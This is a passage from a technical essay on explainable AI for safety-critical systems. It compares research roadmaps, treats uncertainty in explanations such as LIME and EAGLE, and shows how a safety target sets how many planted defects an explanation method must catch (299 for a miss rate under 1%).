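SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) also lists research challenges, 47 of them in eight groups, one of which covers explainability. SafeTRANS is a German transport safety network, and the contributors came from Bosch, Siemens, Volkswagen and several universities, among others. They had already submitted the text to the German research ministry in December 2021.

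*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 open problems, including how to make explanations robust and how to prove an explanation wrong. *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* (Kshirsagar) bases a more recent roadmap on the themes of a 2026 workshop. The roadmap places benchmarks in the next two years, causal explanations for clinical audits in three to five years, and self-explaining autonomous systems later.

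All four agendas call for better ways to evaluate explanations, for explanations that suit their users, and for more work on uncertainty. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because some of them share sources and contributors. Silva Neto and colleagues support their XAI themes by citing a review by Confalonieri, who also co-wrote the manifesto. Wojciech Samek, who studies explanation methods, contributed to both the manifesto and the SafeTRANS roadmap.

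The agendas differ more on safety targets. The table adds Burton, who proposed a shorter agenda for machine-learning safety as a whole.

| Agenda | On evaluating explanations | On safety targets |
|---|---|---|
| Silva Neto and colleagues | Metrics to help developers choose a method | Names them as the purpose, but ties no theme to one |
| SafeTRANS | A way to measure whether an explanation reflects the model | Treats them in detail, but separately from explainability |
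| Longo and colleagues | Shared metrics, user studies and criteria for proving an explanation wrong | Does not address them |
| Kshirsagar | Separate tests of fidelity and plausibility | Discusses safety cases, but no failure rates |
| Burton | Evidence that the measured property relates to failures | Gives each kind of evidence its own target |

SafeTRANS comes closest to the problem among the first four. Engineers normally break a system's safety target down into requirements for each component, which depends on knowing how each type of component fails. SafeTRANS calls this an open issue for machine learning and adds that, for many methods, the effect on risk can hardly be quantified. But its roadmap offers little help in deciding what to study first. In a published example, SafeTRANS scored 47 challenges on how much each contributes to demonstrating system safety and gave 43 of them the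 maximum, including all five on explainability.

Burton asks more of researchers than the others do, arguing that anyone who presents a method for machine-learning safety should show that it measures a property of the model and reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Few papers on explanation methods try to show a reduction in failures.

Some of the manifesto's proposals would also need changing before they could support a safety case. Longo and colleagues suggest adding AI-driven "virtual participants" to user studies because human samples are often small and unrepresentative. A simulated pilot can't show how many errors real pilots catch unless somebody has already compared the two. They also suggest combining several explanation methods by voting, which would not help if all the methods missed the same fault.

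### What would count as success

Research on explanations for practitioners mostly lacks evidence that a particular format leads people to the right verdict. Since 2022, EASA's list of qualities and the ISO/IEC specification on explainability have made it easier to describe a good explanation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) argues that developers still have to work out the requirements carefully for each system, because they have no detailed, easily reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system. SafeTRANS distinguishes three forms of explanation that researchers could compare: "happens because", "happens unless" and "best avoided by". For the gearbox, these might be "grounded because vibration is high", "grounded unless vibration falls by 10%" and "replace the bearing". In a blind test, assessors using a successful format would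 reject more faulty models than colleagues who saw only the test reports, without also rejecting more of the sound ones.

Research on models that are explainable by construction has yet to produce an image model in which an assessor can check every step that matters to a hazard. Little progress has been visible since 2022. One approach makes a network predict through concepts that people recognise, such as "wheel" or "face". Longo and colleagues point out that most such methods need a data set of human-defined concepts, which is expensive to collect and may be incomplete. They also note that a built-in explanation does not lose robustness in the way a separate one can, although the model itself must still be robust. Success would be a pedestrian detector that misses no more people than the best opaque one and lets assessors find planted defects by checking its intermediate steps.

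Approximate explanations need a limit on where they may be wrong, and an average fidelity score doesn't provide one. Formal methods have made progress since 2022, but only for single predictions on small images. For the gearbox model, a useful result would be a surrogate with a proven limit on how much it disagrees with the opaque model across all the readings that failing gearboxes produce.

Developers have many metrics for evaluating explanation methods but lack one that predicts how well a method will find faults. Longo and colleagues describe a software package, Quantus, that contains more than 30 metrics. They also cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 studies of counterfactual methods involved human evaluation. Researchers could calculate a fidelity score for 20 explanation methods on one set of models, then measure how often the same methods detect defects planted in another set. If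 the methods with the best scores also found the most defects, the score would be a less laborious substitute for a detection test. Otherwise, developers should stop citing the score as safety evidence.

Existing assurance patterns are clearer about where evidence should go than about how to get it. Silva Neto and colleagues describe a template by Salay and colleagues for systems that interpret camera images, which includes calculating limits on the probability of meeting a safety goal. But Salay and colleagues gave no further details of how to collect the evidence behind those numbers. Later templates, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, still leave the developer to decide how strong the evidence about a model's internal workings must be. With a good pattern, two assessors working separately would reach the same verdict on the same evidence, and both would reject the case for a model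 with a planted defect.

### How uncertain an explanation is

The remaining theme is uncertainty. An explanation can change even when the model and the input stay the same. LIME, for example, randomly generates new altered copies of the input on each run. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes earlier findings that the ranking of input features can change considerably with this randomness and with the number of copies.

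The simplest check is to run the method again. Let *A* and *B* be the sets of most important inputs from two runs. Their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the first run gives vibration, metal and temperature, and the second gives vibration, metal and engine load, the runs share two of the four inputs named, so *J* is 0.5. An engineer could average *J* over many pairs of runs. A low average is a good reason not to rely on the explanation, but a high average is weaker evidence in its favor, because a method that always named the same three inputs would score 1 for any model.

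An engineer can also put an interval on each score. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, build on earlier versions of LIME that do this with Bayesian regression, which starts from a rough assumption about the scores and updates it with data. The estimated scores are

$$\hat\phi = V Z^\top W y, \qquad V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}$$

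Each row of *Z* is one altered copy of the input, *y* contains the model's outputs for those copies, and *W* gives more weight to copies close to the original. The identity matrix *I* represents the starting assumption that the scores are near zero. If σ is the typical size of the error left over after fitting, and we treat it as known, the 95% interval for input *j* is approximately

$$\hat\phi_j \pm 1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{V_{jj}}$$

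Suppose vibration is the only input, and LIME makes 99 copies, each with full weight and a reading one unit above or below today's. *V* is then 1/100. If σ is 10 percentage points and the score is 4 points per unit of vibration, the interval runs from about 2 to 6. With only 24 copies, *V* is 1/25 and the interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9, so the crew could hardly tell whether vibration mattered.

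Chugh and colleagues' own method, EAGLE, chooses the copies more carefully. At each step it generates candidates and picks those with the largest value of

$$\pi(z)\, z^\top V z$$

where π(*z*) is higher for candidates closer to the original input. If EAGLE has already tried many changes to vibration and few to oil temperature, it will tend to change the temperature next. Its explanations were more reproducible than those of four other methods on tabular and image data. Chugh and colleagues also prove a limit on the total information gained, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so later copies add less and less.

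These intervals cover sampling randomness but can badly understate other errors. Chugh and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the model's outputs near the input follow a straight line plus random noise. Suppose the predicted probability of failure rises whether vibration goes up or down from today's reading. The best straight line is flat, so the score for vibration is zero. More copies would only narrow the interval around zero, making the crew more confident that vibration didn't matter.

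Uncertainty in the input and in the model can also reach the explanation. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, compare two ways to estimate this effect. One is to add random noise many times and recalculate the explanation each time. The other is a formula based on the slopes of the explanation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e) \approx J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

Here each entry of the matrix *J* is the rate at which one part of the explanation changes with one uncertain quantity, and Σ describes the uncertainty in those quantities. Suppose the score for vibration is the model's weight, 0.04, times the reading, 10, which gives 0.40. If the reading has a standard deviation of 0.5, it contributes 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the uncertainty of the score. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.01, it contributes 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. Assuming the two are independent, the total is √(0.02²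 + 0.10²), or about 0.102, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the model, and a better vibration sensor would barely reduce it.

Chiaburu and colleagues tested five attribution methods on handwritten digits and on data about cars' fuel consumption. When they added noise to the model's weights, the formula agreed well with the repeated calculations. Results were less consistent when they added noise to the inputs. On the car data, small amounts of noise did not change the gradient and guided backpropagation explanations at all, probably because the network's slope is constant over short distances. On the digits, explanations from all four gradient-based methods varied as much under tiny amounts of noise as under larger ones, which the formula did not predict.

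An explanation that never changes could easily give an assessor false confidence, since the method may just be insensitive to small changes in the input. The experiment also averaged over only ten random samples from each data set and changed only the last layer's weights, so the formula may work less well for a full-sized driving network.

The uncertainty a safety case should account for depends on the claim. A claim about the network installed in a car doesn't need to allow for the weights that another training run might have produced, because the installed weights are fixed. But a claim that each monthly update will also ignore crossing markings is about the training process, so it needs to allow for differences between training runs. To support that claim, the manufacturer could train ten networks from different starting points and compare their explanations.

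*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that LIME ignores the model's confidence in its own prediction, so a prediction made with little confidence may still come with a clear explanation. Newer methods try to explain the uncertainty itself, for instance by tracing a detector's uncertainty to glare in one corner of the image. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller and Chiaburu, 2026) tests whether deliberately increasing a model's uncertainty also increases the uncertainty that these methods assign to the inputs. It uses eight metrics and finds that no single one is enough to judge a method.

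Some errors in these estimates matter more for safety than others. SafeTRANS suggests that a system should never underestimate the probability of a dangerous situation, whereas overestimates may be tolerable. Research on this theme would succeed if it produced 95% intervals that contain the correct score about 95% of the time on models with known formulas, including models with sharp bends.

### From a hazard to a piece of evidence

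Progress on all six themes could still leave a gap between an explanation and a safety target. Burton's example of a pedestrian detector can help identify what would fill it. The detector must find each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of *N* images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. Burton lists shortcuts in the training data as a cause of false detections, but they can also cause misses. A detector that has learned to look for people near crossing markings may miss someone who steps out between parked cars.

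The numbers in the table are invented, and the measured result is hypothetical.

| Link | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car keeps driving towards a person the detector has missed |
| Safety target | At most one such event in 10 million hours, with a tenth of that rate allowed for background shortcuts |
| Claim | Removing any one background feature lowers the detection rate for people in the critical range by at most 5 percentage points |
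| Explanation method | Software groups similar saliency maps, and a reviewer names any suspicious feature |
| Threshold | The method misses fewer than 1% of shortcuts that would make the claim false |
| Measured result | Reviewers catch 299 of 299 planted shortcuts |
| Remaining doubt | Real shortcuts may be harder to find than planted ones |

The threshold comes from the safety target. Let *q* be the probability that a newly trained detector has such a shortcut, *m* the share of shortcuts that the method misses, and *h* the rate of dangerous events if a detector with a shortcut goes into service. If engineers repair every shortcut that reviewers find, the expected rate from the remaining ones is *qmh*. This must be no higher than the allowance *b*, so

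$$m \le \frac{b}{q\,h}$$

The allowance is a tenth of 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If *q* is 10% and *h* is 10⁻⁵ per hour, *m* can be at most 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 10⁻⁵), which is 1%.

Both *q* and *h* are hard to estimate. A manufacturer could base *q* on its earlier detectors, but only if it had found most of their shortcuts. It could estimate *h* by planting shortcuts in detectors and testing them on recorded traffic. If the true *h* is ten times the estimate, the method must miss no more than 0.1% of shortcuts.

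The average also hides how unevenly the risk is spread. With these numbers, one detector in 1,000 would go into service with a shortcut and cause dangerous events at 100 times the rate that the whole safety target allows. The other 999 would cause none from shortcuts. A regulator might reasonably refuse to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fleet that dangerous, even though the expected rate met the target.

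### Why it takes 299 planted defects

Suppose a method misses exactly 1% of a class of defects. The chance that it catches all of *n* independent defects is 0.99ⁿ. As with failure-free test hours, this chance must be at most 5% to claim with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is lower than 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.07$$

The smallest whole number is 299.

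| Claim about the miss rate | Planted defects needed, with none missed |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 |
| Under 5% | 59 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |

To claim a miss rate under 1%, researchers need a test with 473 defects if the method misses one, and 628 if it misses two. They must choose the number of defects before they start, because continuing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence level. They also need sound models to measure false alarms. With 59 sound models and no false alarms, they could claim a false-alarm rate under 5%. By comparison, the test on audio classifiers, one of the better-designed experiments so far, had four shortcuts for the method to find.

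Independence is hard to achieve. Suppose researchers make 299 defects by planting 13 kinds of cue in 23 versions each, such as a tag in different colours and corners. If a method that finds one version of a cue always finds the others, the test contains only 13 independent defects. A perfect result would then rule out only miss rates above about 21%.

Even 299 independent planted defects may not represent real ones. People plant cues they can think of and name, while real shortcuts, such as the padding around the aeroplane pictures, may be ones nobody thought to look for. Planted cues are often strong, because researchers need to be sure the model has learned them. A real detector might combine several weak cues, none of which stands out on a saliency map. Reviewers will probably also search harder than they normally would if they know that most of the models in a test are faulty.

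A small group of unusual defects can undo the result. Suppose the method misses 1% of the defects that resemble the planted ones, but half of those that don't, and a tenth of real defects are of the second kind. The overall miss rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.059$$

or nearly 6%, which is about six times the threshold.

Researchers could reduce this doubt by collecting real defects. Whenever a manufacturer discovered a shortcut by some other means, such as an accident investigation, it could give the old model to reviewers who didn't know about the fault and see whether they found it. A record of 29 such defects, all caught, would support a miss rate under 10%. The record would still leave out defects that nobody had discovered, but it would be much better evidence than planted cues alone.

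### Whether the effort belongs elsewhere

A manufacturer might reasonably object that it could spend the money better. Training hundreds of faulty detectors and paying people to review them would be expensive, and the result would apply only to one explanation method, one class of defect and similar models. Burton also warns that metrics based on a model's internals may not directly measure the properties that lead to failures. In the case studies, simpler methods matched or beat saliency maps at grouping a vision system's errors and at warning that a car was about to leave the road.

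Runtime monitors are a particularly good use of the budget. Burton suggests comparing the detector's output with data from other sensors to catch missed pedestrians. A radar check might plausibly catch 90% of the misses that a background shortcut causes, because radar doesn't respond to painted markings the way a camera does. The dangerous rate *h* would then fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the explanation method could be allowed to miss up to 10% of shortcuts. To demonstrate this, it would have to find all of 29 planted defects, instead of all of 299. The manufacturer would have to test the radar check too, but the check would also protect against faults unrelated to shortcuts.

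For a system with a few meaningful inputs, such as the gearbox model, an equally accurate decision tree may take even less effort, because nobody has to measure how well a post-hoc explanation works.

The best argument for explanations is that they can suggest faults that testers would not have thought to test for. Engineers can check whether a detector relies on crossing markings by removing the markings from the images and measuring the effect, without any saliency map, but only once someone has suggested that it might. Explanations provided that suggestion for the source tag in the horse pictures and the shoulder position in the chest X-rays. SafeTRANS suggests a similar use during development, in which explanations reveal flaws in a model and guide its retraining. Such a method can be useful to developers even if its detection rate is too low for a safety case.

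A direct comparison would make this reply more convincing. Two teams could examine the same detectors, some with planted defects, for the same number of hours. One team would have saliency maps, and the other would have only test images and tools for altering them. If the team with the maps found more defects without raising more false alarms, the number of extra defects would be a measure of the maps' benefit. Silva Neto and colleagues also recommend research into the cost of the whole assurance process, because a method that works may still be too expensive for a real project.

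Until someone runs such a comparison, the objection seems right about defects engineers can already name and about warnings during operation. Research on explanations for safety should therefore concentrate on finding unknown defects before deployment, where the alternatives are weakest.
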